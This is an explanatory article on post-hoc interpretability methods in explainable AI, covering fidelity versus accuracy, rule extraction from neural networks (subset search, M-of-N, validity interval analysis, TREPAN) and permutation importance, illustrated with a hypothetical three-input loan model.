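# Post-hoc interpretability methods in explainable AI: how they are classified and what they promise users

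## What a post-hoc explanation is

A post-hoc explanation is an account of how a machine-learning model behaves or works, produced after training and without changing the model. A bank might want one for a customer it has refused, and a developer might want one to find out why a model keeps getting a certain kind of case wrong. Methods for producing these explanations make up a large part of explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Researchers in the late 1980s began by turning small neural networks into lists of if-then rules. The term now also covers numerical scores for the importance of each input and the reasons that language models give for their own answers.

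### What training leaves behind

To train a model, a developer chooses the general form of a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an algorithm adjusts them until the function's outputs are close to the right answers for a set of examples. The parameters then stay fixed, and the model computes outputs from inputs by arithmetic. It contains no statement of why a given input leads to a given output, because nobody wrote one.

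A person can follow the arithmetic in a model with a handful of parameters. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, passes its input through many layers of such arithmetic. Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, points out that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which no human can trace. Large language models are even bigger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone can download them, but reading them at one per second would take almost 89,000 years. Reading them would not help much either, because what matters is how they work together. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a trained network as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

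A model is a black box if, in practice, people can examine only its inputs and outputs. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model may be a black box because its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. A bank's formula with three lines of arithmetic is as much a black box as a neural network to an applicant who never sees it.

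### A loan model with eight possible inputs

A hypothetical lender uses a model that takes three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: whether they have a steady income, low debt, and a long credit history. The model approves applicants who have at least two of the three. There are eight possible kinds of applicant.

| Applicant | Steady income | Low debt | Long credit history | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
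| 1 | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | approve |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | approve |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | approve |
| 5 | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 6 | no | yes | no | refuse |
| 7 | no | no | yes | refuse |
| 8 | no | no | no | refuse |

Training might have given the lender four numbers: weights of 0.91 for steady income, 1.07 for low debt and 0.98 for a long history, and a threshold of 1.6. The model adds up the weights of the conditions that hold and approves if the total exceeds the threshold. Training would not have produced the rule "at least two of three" in words. To derive the rule from the numbers, someone has to notice that no single weight exceeds 1.6 but even the two smallest add up to more than that (0.91 + 0.98 = 1.89).

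That investigation fits the definition of post-hoc methods in *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which says they take a trained model as input and extract information about the relationships it has learned. A learned relationship is a dependence between inputs and output that the model uses, whether or not it holds in the world. In the lender's model, for example, a long credit history can make up for high debt if income is steady, but people in that position may not actually repay their loans.

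The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to make a model interpretable by design, keeping it simple enough during training that people can read it directly. A developer might allow only short rule lists, or weighted sums in which most weights are zero. Murdoch and colleagues note that such limits can reduce predictive accuracy when the pattern in the data is complicated, whereas a post-hoc method leaves the model, and so its accuracy, unchanged. However, ordinary training rewards only good predictions. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), post-hoc methods can succeed on the resulting model, but this is not guaranteed because the model was not trained to support them.

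A model with a simple form can still be too long to follow. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposes a strict test called simulatability, which a model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A long rule list fails this test, and even a short condition can produce one. Written as separate if-then rules, "at least two of three" takes three rules, one for each pair, while "at least six of eleven" takes 462. The border between interpretability by design and post-hoc explanation is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Logistic regression is a standard example of a model interpretable by design, but most people can use its coefficients only after further calculation, which Molnar counts as close to post-hoc work. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*,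 warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs checking.

### What a method covers and what it needs

A global explanation describes how the model behaves on all inputs, for example "approve when at least two conditions hold". A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the refusal of applicant 5.

Methods also differ in the access they require. A model-specific method works on only one kind of model, usually because it reads the model's internals. Comparing weights with a threshold, for example, requires a model that has both. A model-agnostic method works on any model it can query. Anyone could recover the whole table by submitting the eight applicants and recording the answers, whether the model was a neural network or just four numbers. This quickly becomes impractical with more facts about each applicant, since thirty yes-or-no facts would give more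 than a billion combinations. Model-agnostic methods therefore use a sample of inputs, often altered versions of real ones, and their results depend partly on which inputs they tried.

Some post-hoc methods train a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, on the original model's outputs instead of on real outcomes. People then read the surrogate in place of the original. Rule extraction, the oldest family of post-hoc methods, derives if-then rules or a decision tree that reproduces a trained model's decisions.

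### Accuracy and fidelity

Suppose someone approximates the loan model with a single rule that approves applicants with a steady income and refuses the rest. This surrogate gives the same answer as the model for applicants 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. It differs on applicant 4, whom the model approves despite an unsteady income, and on applicant 5, whom the model refuses despite a steady one. The surrogate's fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the model's on stated data, is therefore 6 out of 8.

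The count did not depend on whether anyone repaid a loan. Predictive accuracy does, because it measures how often, or how closely, outputs match the truth. The four cases below use different repayment outcomes but the same model and surrogate.

| Who in fact repays | Model's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who meet at least two conditions | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
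| Those with a steady income | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Those with low debt | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Those who meet fewer than two conditions | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The last column is the same in every row. In the second row, the surrogate predicts repayment better than the model does, but that doesn't make it a better explanation of the model. In the fourth, the model is wrong about everybody, and the surrogate copies three quarters of its mistakes. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, makes the more general point that a surrogate may reproduce its target's errors, so fidelity and accuracy need to be assessed separately.

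A surrogate with high fidelity to an accurate model is also highly accurate, as Molnar notes in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*. The surrogate can be wrong about repayment only where the model is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate cannot exceed the model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the surrogate agrees with the model 99% of the time and the model is right 95% of the time, the surrogate is right at least 94% of the time.

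The guarantee weakens as agreement loosens, and *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives an example where this matters. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Against actual costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, while an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78. Despite scoring 0.92 against the network, the surrogate missed what made the network more accurate than an ordinary linear model.

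The definition of fidelity also needs the words "on stated data" because fidelity depends on how common each kind of applicant is in the data. The figure of 6 of 8 counts every kind equally. If nine in ten real applicants met either all three conditions or none, and the rest were spread evenly among the other six kinds, the same one-question surrogate would agree with the model about 97% of the time, though it would still be wrong about every applicant of kinds 4 and 5.

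A surrogate can be accurate on average and still be wrong at the point it is meant to explain. For example, the surrogate is wrong about applicant 4 but right about the three kinds of applicant who differ from her in a single answer (1, 6 and 7). Burger measured a milder version of this by fitting surrogates around 50 points on the border between a small network's two classes. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.109 close to those points, compared with 0.054 over the whole neighbourhoods.

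### Faithfulness and comprehensibility

Two models can also give identical answers for different reasons. Suppose that, among the lender's past customers, the people with a long credit history are exactly the people over forty. A surrogate that approves applicants who meet any two of three conditions (steady income, low debt and age over forty) will then agree with the model on every past customer, so its fidelity on that data is perfect. But it would give a refused thirty-year-old a false reason, their age, which the model never receives.

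This surrogate lacks faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it correctly represents what the model's output depends on, or how the model computed it. Murdoch and colleagues call a very similar property descriptive accuracy, and many papers use "fidelity" for both ideas, so readers may need to check which two things a reported score compares. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain from the phenomenon to the model to the explanation, where accuracy tests the first link and faithfulness the second. Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation that simplifies a model loses something.

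We can check an explanation of the loan model against the model's four numbers and eight rows, but nobody has a comparable answer key for a real network.

Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow an explanation. Researchers often approximate it by length, such as the number of rules, or test how well people can predict the model's behaviour from the explanation. Even in the loan model, there is a trade-off between comprehensibility and fidelity. The one-question surrogate is about as short as an explanation can be, but it gets two of the eight inputs wrong. Adding a second question doesn't improve fidelity, because the ignored third condition determines the model's output whenever the other two answers differ. Any rule that ignores one of the three conditions therefore agrees with the model on at most 6 of 8 inputs.

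### Four explanations of one refusal

Applicant 5 has a steady income, high debt and a short credit history, and the model refuses her. The lender could explain this to her in any of these forms:

- A rule: "The model refuses everyone who has high debt and a short credit history."
- A feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution: "Starting from an average approval rate of 1/2, your steady income added 1/6, and your high debt and your short history each took away 1/3."
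- A counterfactual explanation, which names a small change that would have altered the output: "Had your debt been low, the model would have approved you."
- A similar past case: "The model also refused an earlier applicant with high debt and a short history, whose income was unsteady."

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) sets out the same four kinds side by side for a model that sorts people by income. All four sentences above are true of the loan model, but she would use each differently. The counterfactual gives her something to work on but omits that a longer credit history would have served equally well. The attribution covers all three inputs, but its numbers depend on a convention for dividing up a joint effect, and she cannot learn from them which change would be enough. To choose the past case, someone has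 to decide what counts as similar. For neural networks, Lipton describes a method from 1999 that picks the cases closest together in the network's internal representation.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that post-hoc explanations are meant to help users judge how far to trust a model and to let them contest wrong decisions. Critics doubt that these explanations are true to the model, because an explanation of a real black box is a simplified version of it. Rudin argues that a version that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary.

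## Turning neural networks into rules, 1988 to 1998

Rule extraction began as an attempt to explain neural networks' conclusions in the way older AI programs could explain theirs. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. When a doctor asked MYCIN, an expert system that advised on bacterial infections, how it had reached a conclusion, the program could display the rules it had applied. A neural network learns from examples instead of interviews, so it has no such rules to display. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compare a trained network to Pierre de Fermat, who claimed to have a proof of his last theorem but left no record of it.

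Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might never reach their full potential without some form of explanation. Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997), in *The truth is in there*, called the lack of explanation a recognised impediment to wider use. According to Baron, in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, researchers first studied the internal workings of particular networks, but their findings applied only to the problem at hand, so they looked for something more general, like the rules of an expert system.

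*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) lists several uses for such rules. A hospital could check how a diagnostic network reaches its decisions before relying on it, a scientist could see which patterns a network had learned, and a developer could use the rules to choose better inputs. Craven intended rule extraction for problems where networks predict better than algorithms that learn rules or trees directly from data.

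### Searching a unit's weights

A neural network consists of units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. It then passes on a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the total is well above the unit's threshold and close to 0 if it is well below. If we treat every unit as either on or off, we can replace each one with rules that state when it is on.

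A single unit can reproduce the loan model. For example, each of the three conditions (steady income, low debt and long credit history) can have a weight of 2, with a threshold of 3. One condition contributes 2, which is below the threshold, and any two contribute 4, which is above it, so the unit makes the same eight decisions as before.

Subset search looks for sets of conditions that push the total over the threshold whatever the other inputs are. It tries single conditions first and finds none that is enough. It then tries pairs, all of which are enough, and returns three rules:

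- If steady income and low debt, approve.
- If steady income and long credit history, approve.
- If low debt and long credit history, approve.

The full set of three conditions also exceeds the threshold, but the search discards it because the shorter rules already cover it.

Negative weights complicate the search slightly. Suppose the lender adds a fourth input, a recent default, with a weight of −2. Two good conditions now guarantee approval only if there was no default, since 4 − 2 is less than 3. All three guarantee it even with a default, because 6 − 2 is still more than 3. The search returns four rules. It can skip any rule that requires a default, because a default can only lower the total. Craven points out how much this reduces the search. With *n* yes-or-no inputs, a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, which gives 3ⁿ possible rules. If the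 sign of each weight rules out one of these options, 2ⁿ remain. For ten inputs, that is 1,024 rules instead of 59,049. For a hundred inputs, both numbers are too large to search.

Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, introduced the KT algorithm, a search of this kind that works on networks with one or several layers. It produces rules that confirm a conclusion and rules that exclude it. For a network with several layers, it first finds rules that describe the output unit in terms of the hidden units (those between input and output), then rules that describe each hidden unit in terms of the inputs, and finally combines the two sets. Fu tested the algorithm on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors.

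An earlier paper by Saito and Nakano, *Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model* (1988), is often grouped with Fu's because it also searches through combinations of conditions. ("PDP", for parallel distributed processing, was then a name for neural networks.) However, Saito and Nakano tested each combination by running the whole network rather than reading the weights of individual units. According to Craven, they switched on the inputs the rule required, left the others off, and checked that the network gave the expected answer. They then switched on the inputs the rule prohibited and checked that the answer changed.

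This test can accept false rules. For example, a unit might have a threshold of 3, a weight of 4 for steady income, and weights of −2 each for a recent default and a past bankruptcy. The rule "if steady income and no default, approve" passes both parts of the test, since the total is 4 without the default and 2 with it. But the unit rejects applicants with a steady income, no default and a past bankruptcy. The test misses these applicants because it leaves the bankruptcy input off throughout.

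Even when every extracted rule is correct, there may be far too many. Written as separate rules, "at least 5 of 10" takes 252, one for each set of five conditions, and "at least 10 of 20" takes 184,756. Saito and Nakano limited the length of their rules to keep the search manageable. Towell and Shavlik report that, even with at most four conditions per rule, Saito and Nakano got more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs. This limit also makes some patterns impossible to express, such as "at least 5 of 10", for which every correct approval rule needs at least five conditions.

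### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the long lists from subset search often amounted to "at least *m* of these *n* conditions", so they designed a method, M-of-N, to look for that pattern directly. For the loan unit, it returns the single rule "if at least 2 of {steady income, low debt, long credit history}, approve". The four rules for the version with a default input also become one, which requires at least 3 of {steady income, low debt, long credit history, no default}. The form can still express plain "and" and "or" rules, because "*n* of *n*" means "all of them" and "1 of *n*" means "any of them".

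The method treats conditions with similar weights as interchangeable. It has six steps:

1. Group the links into each unit by weight, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Set every weight in a group to the group's average.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit is on, and groups that no training example needs.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when units turn on.
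5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, rewrite the rule without weights.

The loan model's original weights of 0.91, 1.07 and 0.98 form one group with an average of about 0.99. With the original threshold of 1.6, this average again gives a 2-of-3 rule.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example in which some links drop out. A unit has a threshold of 10.9 and seven incoming links, three heavy ones with an average weight of 6.1 and four light ones with an average of 1.1. With one heavy link and all four light links on, the total is 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is below the threshold. Two heavy links alone give 12.2, which is above it. The light links therefore never make a difference, and the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3 heavy links". Units in which several groups matter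 are harder to simplify. If removing the weights would take more than five rules, the method keeps the weights.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. They used a program called KBANN to convert biologists' existing rules about promoters into networks, then trained the networks on examples. M-of-N turned one of these networks, which had about 3,000 links, back into nine rules. On the same problem, subset search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in total, even though they had capped the number of rules it could return.

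The M-of-N rules classified new promoter examples about as accurately as the networks did, but the subset rules were clearly worse. The extracted rules also showed that the network had learned to ignore the biologists' rules about the twist of the DNA helix. A program that revised the biologists' rules directly, without a neural network, dropped the same ones, which makes it more likely that the data, rather than a quirk of the extraction method, explain the omission.

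Fidelity was less even. On the second problem, finding the boundaries where cells cut out surplus DNA, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 93% of training examples and the subset rules on 86%. The M-of-N rules agreed with the network 95% of the time when it was right, but only 31% when it was wrong. For promoters, the figures were 98% and 10%. Networks make few mistakes on their training examples, so these disagreements barely affect the overall score. But a developer who reads the rules to find out why the network goes wrong will find that they don't reproduce most of its errors.

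Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training examples. Removing these links may make the rules better at predicting new cases than a more exact copy of the network, but it also makes them a less complete description of the network.

The method depends heavily on how KBANN sets up the network. The weights start in groups because they come from rules, and the hidden units have names because each stands for a concept in the biologists' theory. Towell and Shavlik say that networks with random starting weights violate the method's assumptions. Craven and Shavlik later extended the method to ordinary networks, but had to change the training so that the weights would cluster.

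### Proving a rule with intervals

Treating a unit as on or off can discard information that the rest of the network uses. With a standard logistic function, the loan unit outputs 0.73 when two conditions hold and 0.95 when all three do. If this output is the final decision, counting everything above 0.5 as "approve" does no harm. If it feeds into other units, the difference between 0.73 and 0.95 may change their outputs, and a rule that describes the unit as "on" omits that difference. Networks also often spread one concept over many units, so a rule about any single unit means little to a reader.

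Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* avoids both problems by relating the inputs directly to the final output. His method, validity interval analysis, checks whether a proposed rule holds for the whole network by assuming the rule is false and looking for a contradiction.

The analysis tests the proposed rule "if steady income and low debt, approve" by giving every unit an interval of possible values. Steady income and low debt are fixed at 1, and credit history can be anything from 0 to 1, so the total must lie between 4 and 6. If the rule were false, the unit would refuse some such applicant, whose total would have to be at most 3. No total can be both at least 4 and at most 3, which proves the rule.

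The rule "if steady income, approve" fixes only income, so the total can be anywhere from 2 to 6. Assuming a refusal narrows this to between 2 and 3. The analysis then works backwards from the total to the inputs. Income already contributes 2, so the other two inputs can contribute at most 1 between them, and neither can be above 0.5. The intervals have shrunk but none is empty, so the analysis has not proved the rule. In this case the rule is false, because the unit refuses applicants who have a steady income and nothing else.

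In a network with several layers, the analysis repeats these forward and backward steps one layer at a time. It converts each unit's output interval into limits on the unit's weighted input sum. These limits are linear, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest values possible for each unit in the previous layer. The intervals never widen, and if the analysis reaches a contradiction, the rule holds for every input it covers. However, because the analysis handles each layer separately, it can miss how hidden units vary together and fail to prove a true rule.

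To find a rule, Thrun starts with a single example, which counts as a rule covering only itself, and gradually widens its intervals for as long as the analysis can prove the result. He tried this on a network that modelled a five-jointed robot arm that would hit the table in some positions. Under one rule, the arm was safe whenever the second joint was at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees. The rule had started with ten limits on the joints but needed only two, and it covered 17.1% of all possible positions.

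Few rules were that general. The first ten covered 30.2% of positions on average, the first hundred 47.8%, the first thousand 61.6% and the first ten thousand 84.4%. The remaining positions lay close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. That boundary is curved, and each rule describes a box with straight sides, so no finite number of rules can fill the space. In *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, Duch calls the method's rules numerous and too specific, and wonders whether anyone has used the method much. Thrun himself wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description", and doubted that an accurate and compact set of rules exists for every network.

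### Learning a tree from the network's answers

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik gave up on exact rules and treated extraction as another learning problem. Their algorithm, TREPAN (1996), learns a decision tree from examples that the network has labelled. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a final decision. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has only the training data and runs short of examples as it splits them into smaller groups, but TREPAN can always generate more inputs and run the network on them. Learning theorists call a source that supplies the right answer to any query an oracle, and the network serves as one here, with "right" meaning only that the answer matches the network's output.

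The algorithm first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's outputs. It then grows the tree by repeating four steps.

The first is to choose which branch to extend. For each branch end, called a node, TREPAN estimates its reach, which is the share of inputs that arrive there, and its fidelity, which is how often the tree's current answer there matches the network's. It extends the node with the highest value of

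reach × (1 − fidelity),

which is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node and get the wrong answer. A node with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 95% scores 0.02. One with a reach of only 10% but a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN extends it first. Most tree-learning algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN's order means that if a user stops it early to keep the tree short, it has already dealt with the largest sources of disagreement it could find.

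Next, TREPAN generates inputs that would reach the chosen node. If the path to the node requires low debt, it generates applicants with low debt and draws their other characteristics at random, according to how common each value is in the training data. In the 1996 experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, to choose a question.

In the third step, TREPAN chooses that question. It starts with the best question about a single input and tries to improve it by adding conditions, either keeping the number that must be met the same or raising it by one. For the loan model, it might start with steady income, which removes 0.19 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about the decision across the eight kinds of applicant. "At least 2 of {steady income, low debt}" removes 0.31 bits, and adding long credit history to the list removes the whole bit. The finished tree matches the model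 on all eight inputs with this single question, while a tree limited to one condition per question would need five.

Finally, TREPAN decides whether each new node needs further questions. It adds none if there is less than a 5% chance that the most common answer accounts for under 95% of the inputs that reach the node. By a formula in Craven's thesis, 52 inputs would be enough if they all had the same answer. The user can also limit the size of the whole tree, and Craven and Shavlik set this limit at 15 questions.

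Craven acknowledges that TREPAN ignores the connections between characteristics when it invents inputs, because it draws each characteristic separately. It could invent a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of credit history, for example. The version in the thesis reduces this problem by re-estimating how common each value is among the examples that reach a given node, if those examples differ significantly from the ones higher up the tree. It still misses some connections, so some of the inputs on which TREPAN tries to match the network would never occur.

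### What TREPAN achieved on four datasets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on diagnosing heart disease (303 patients), recognising promoters (468 DNA sequences), recognising protein-coding DNA (20,000 examples), and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes (435 members). They compared its trees with those of two algorithms that learn directly from the training data. C4.5, which was widely used, builds trees from questions that each involve one input, and ID2-of-3 uses *m*-of-*n* questions like TREPAN's. All the percentages in this table come from examples kept out of training.

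| Dataset | TREPAN's fidelity | TREPAN's accuracy | Network's accuracy | ID2-of-3's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% |

On the heart disease dataset, the network was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than C4.5, and the extracted tree was 10.8 points more accurate than C4.5. On every dataset, the extracted tree was less accurate than the network but more accurate than both trees learned directly from the data, although its advantage over those trees was not statistically significant on the promoters dataset. Training a network first could therefore lead to a more accurate readable tree, even when nobody planned to use the network itself.

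Fidelity was unusually low on the promoter task. The tree disagreed with the network on about one sequence in seven, and it matched the true answer more often (87.6%) than it matched the network (85.7%). Each task has only two possible answers, so exactly one of the two is right whenever the tree and the network disagree. The published figures therefore imply that the promoter tree repeated only about 40% of the network's errors, compared with about 58% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. The heart disease tree is a fairly good guide to the network's mistakes as well as its successes. The promoter tree has the same weakness as Towell and Shavlik's rules.

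Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by counting the questions in each tree and the conditions in those questions, and did not ask anyone to read the trees.

| Dataset | C4.5: questions (conditions) | ID2-of-3: questions (conditions) | TREPAN: questions (conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 (17.5) | 15.7 (48.8) | 11.8 (20.8) |
| Promoters | 11.2 (11.2) | 12.6 (47.5) | 9.2 (23.8) |
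| Protein coding | 155.0 (155.0) | 66.0 (455.3) | 10.0 (36.0) |
| Voting | 20.1 (20.1) | 19.2 (77.3) | 11.2 (20.8) |

TREPAN's trees had the fewest questions on every dataset, but the questions were longer, and on the promoters dataset its tree had twice as many conditions as C4.5's. Its advantage was clearest on the protein-coding dataset, where its tree had 36 conditions and C4.5's had 155. Part of that difference comes from the 15-question limit, which applied only to TREPAN.

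Craven's thesis includes a later round of experiments with larger samples and a limit of 31 questions. Fidelity on promoters rose by about three percentage points to 89.1%, but the average tree grew to 105.5 conditions, more than four times as many as before. On heart disease, fidelity rose from 94.1% to 96.0% with only a few extra conditions. The fidelity a short tree can achieve evidently depends on what the network has learned.

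The thesis also applies TREPAN to groups of twenty networks that jointly diagnosed faults on telephone lines. A group had more than 10,000 weights and thresholds on average, and the extracted trees had between nine and ten questions and a fidelity of 89.3%. TREPAN does not use those weights, so it works the same way on twenty networks as on one. Craven and Shavlik noted that the algorithm would work just as well on models that are not neural networks, which makes it what is now called model-agnostic.

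### The classification of 1995

By the mid-1990s researchers had developed dozens of rule extraction methods, but had tested them on different problems and judged them by different standards. Andrews and colleagues proposed common criteria for classifying the methods, which Duch summarises: the form of the rules, how far the method uses the network's internals (translucency), whether it needs special training, the quality of the rules, and how much computation it takes.

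Translucency became the best known of these. A decompositional method reads the network's units and weights, writes rules for individual units and then combines them. A pedagogical method only queries the network for outputs and writes rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. An eclectic method combines elements of both. For example, DEDEC, by Tickle, Orlowski and Diederich, uses the network's weights to find which inputs matter most and then learns rules from cases described by those inputs alone.

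The four algorithms compare as follows.

| | Subset search | M-of-N | Validity interval analysis | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of rules | All listed conditions must hold | At least *m* of *n*, sometimes with weights | Each listed input must lie in a range | Decision tree with *m*-of-*n* questions |
| Translucency | Decompositional in Fu's version | Decompositional | Mixed | Pedagogical |
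| Special training | None, but units should be close to on or off | Weights must fall into groups | None | None |
| Computation | Grows exponentially with a unit's links | Grows roughly with the cube of a unit's links | Many linear programs for each rule | Many runs of the network for each question |

Two of the methods are hard to classify. Saito and Nakano's version of subset search is closer to pedagogical, because it tests rules by running the whole network. Validity interval analysis produces rules that go straight from inputs to outputs, as a pedagogical method does, but proving any of them requires reading every weight. Craven and Duch both call it "global" because of the rules it produces. In this older usage, "global" and "local" distinguish rules about the whole network from rules about a single unit. The terms do not indicate whether an explanation covers all inputs or one prediction.

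A method that works only on networks specially trained to push their weights into groups may not count as fully post-hoc, because the developer has to plan for it in advance and the resulting network is partly interpretable by design. Craven objects that such training also changes what a network tends to learn. If an ordinary network would have predicted better, explaining the specially trained one leaves the better model unexplained.

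Rule quality covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Networks usually start from random weights, so two training runs on the same data give different networks. The extraction is consistent if the rules from both runs classify new examples in the same way. A lender that retrained its model every month would want this, since applicants could otherwise get different reasons from one month to the next. Poor consistency can come from the networks rather than the extraction method, because if the two networks treat some applicants differently, rules with high fidelity have to differ as well.

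The 1995 classification dealt mostly with feedforward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, and with explanations in the form of rules. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, extended it to other kinds of network and other forms of explanation. If-then rules about fixed inputs poorly suit recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information from each step to the next. Researchers had instead been extracting finite automata, which are diagrams of the states a system can be in and the inputs that move it from one state to another. Tickle and colleagues also wrote that the field had until recently been "a disparate collection of empirical results", and they asked for a consistent theory of it.

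## Explaining any model and any single prediction, 2001 to 2017

By 2001, random forests had joined neural networks as accurate models that people could not read. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, often a thousand or more. TREPAN had used one decision tree as the readable version of a network, but a thousand trees voting together are about as hard to follow as a network. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, called them "impenetrable". He scrambled one input at a time and measured how much worse the forest's predictions became, instead of looking for rules.

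Between 2001 and 2017, researchers developed methods that work on almost any model and, increasingly, methods that explain one output at a time. Most follow a procedure that *Methods Overview* divides into four steps: take a sample of data, change it, get the model's predictions for the changed data, and summarise the results. The methods differ in what they change and how they summarise the results.

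The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so we can calculate the exact result of each method that suits tabular data. Unless stated otherwise, we assume that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, so the three conditions (steady income, low debt and long credit history) are independent and each holds for half of the applicants.

### Permutation importance

Each tree in a random forest learns from a random sample of the training examples, and the examples outside that sample can serve as a test set for the tree. In 2001, Breiman, in *Random Forests*, used these left-over examples to measure how much a forest depends on each feature:

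1. Shuffle the values of one feature among a tree's left-over examples, and leave everything else as it was.
2. Run the altered examples through the tree and record its votes.
3. After doing this for every tree, compare the most common vote for each example with the right answer.
4. Report the percentage increase in the error rate.

Nothing in this idea requires a forest. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the general formula:

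importance = average loss after shuffling − average loss before shuffling,

where the loss is any measure of how far a prediction is from the truth. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two losses instead of subtracting them, and call the result model reliance. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the loss.

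Suppose the people who repay are exactly those who meet at least two conditions, so the loan model is always right. Shuffling income changes its value for half the applicants, on average. A changed value alters the decision only if exactly one of the other two conditions is met, which happens half the time. The model therefore gets a quarter of the applicants wrong after the shuffle, so the importance of income is 0.25. Debt and credit history have the same importance.

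The same model gets different importance scores if different applicants repay. If the people who repay are those with low debt, the model is right about six of the eight kinds of applicant, and shuffling income leaves its accuracy at 75%. Income then has an importance of zero, although the model uses it as before. If the people who repay are those who meet fewer than two conditions, the model is always wrong, and shuffling income raises its accuracy to 25%, an importance of −0.25. Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. It doesn't show whether a higher value makes approval more likely, and it doesn't explain individual decisions.

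Features that carry the same information make the scores even harder to interpret. In a forest that predicted diabetes, Breiman found that feature 2 was by far the most important, followed by features 8 and 6. A forest trained on feature 2 alone had an error rate of 29.7%, compared with 23.1% for a forest trained on all the features. Adding feature 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding feature 6 reduced it to 26.4%. Feature 8 had scored well because the forest used it, but much of its information was already in feature 2.

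Suppose, as an extreme case, that steady income and low debt always go together among the loan model's real applicants. Shuffling income still reduces accuracy by 0.25, but only because it creates applicants with a steady income and high debt, or the reverse, who never occur in reality. An analyst could avoid this by shuffling income only among people with the same debt status. But then nobody's income value changes, so its importance is zero, and the same is true of debt. Credit history also scores zero, because it cannot change the model's decision when the other two conditions agree. The restricted shuffle therefore gives all three features of a perfectly accurate model a score of zero. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes how the ordinary shuffle forces the model to extrapolate and how the restricted one can substantially underestimate importance.

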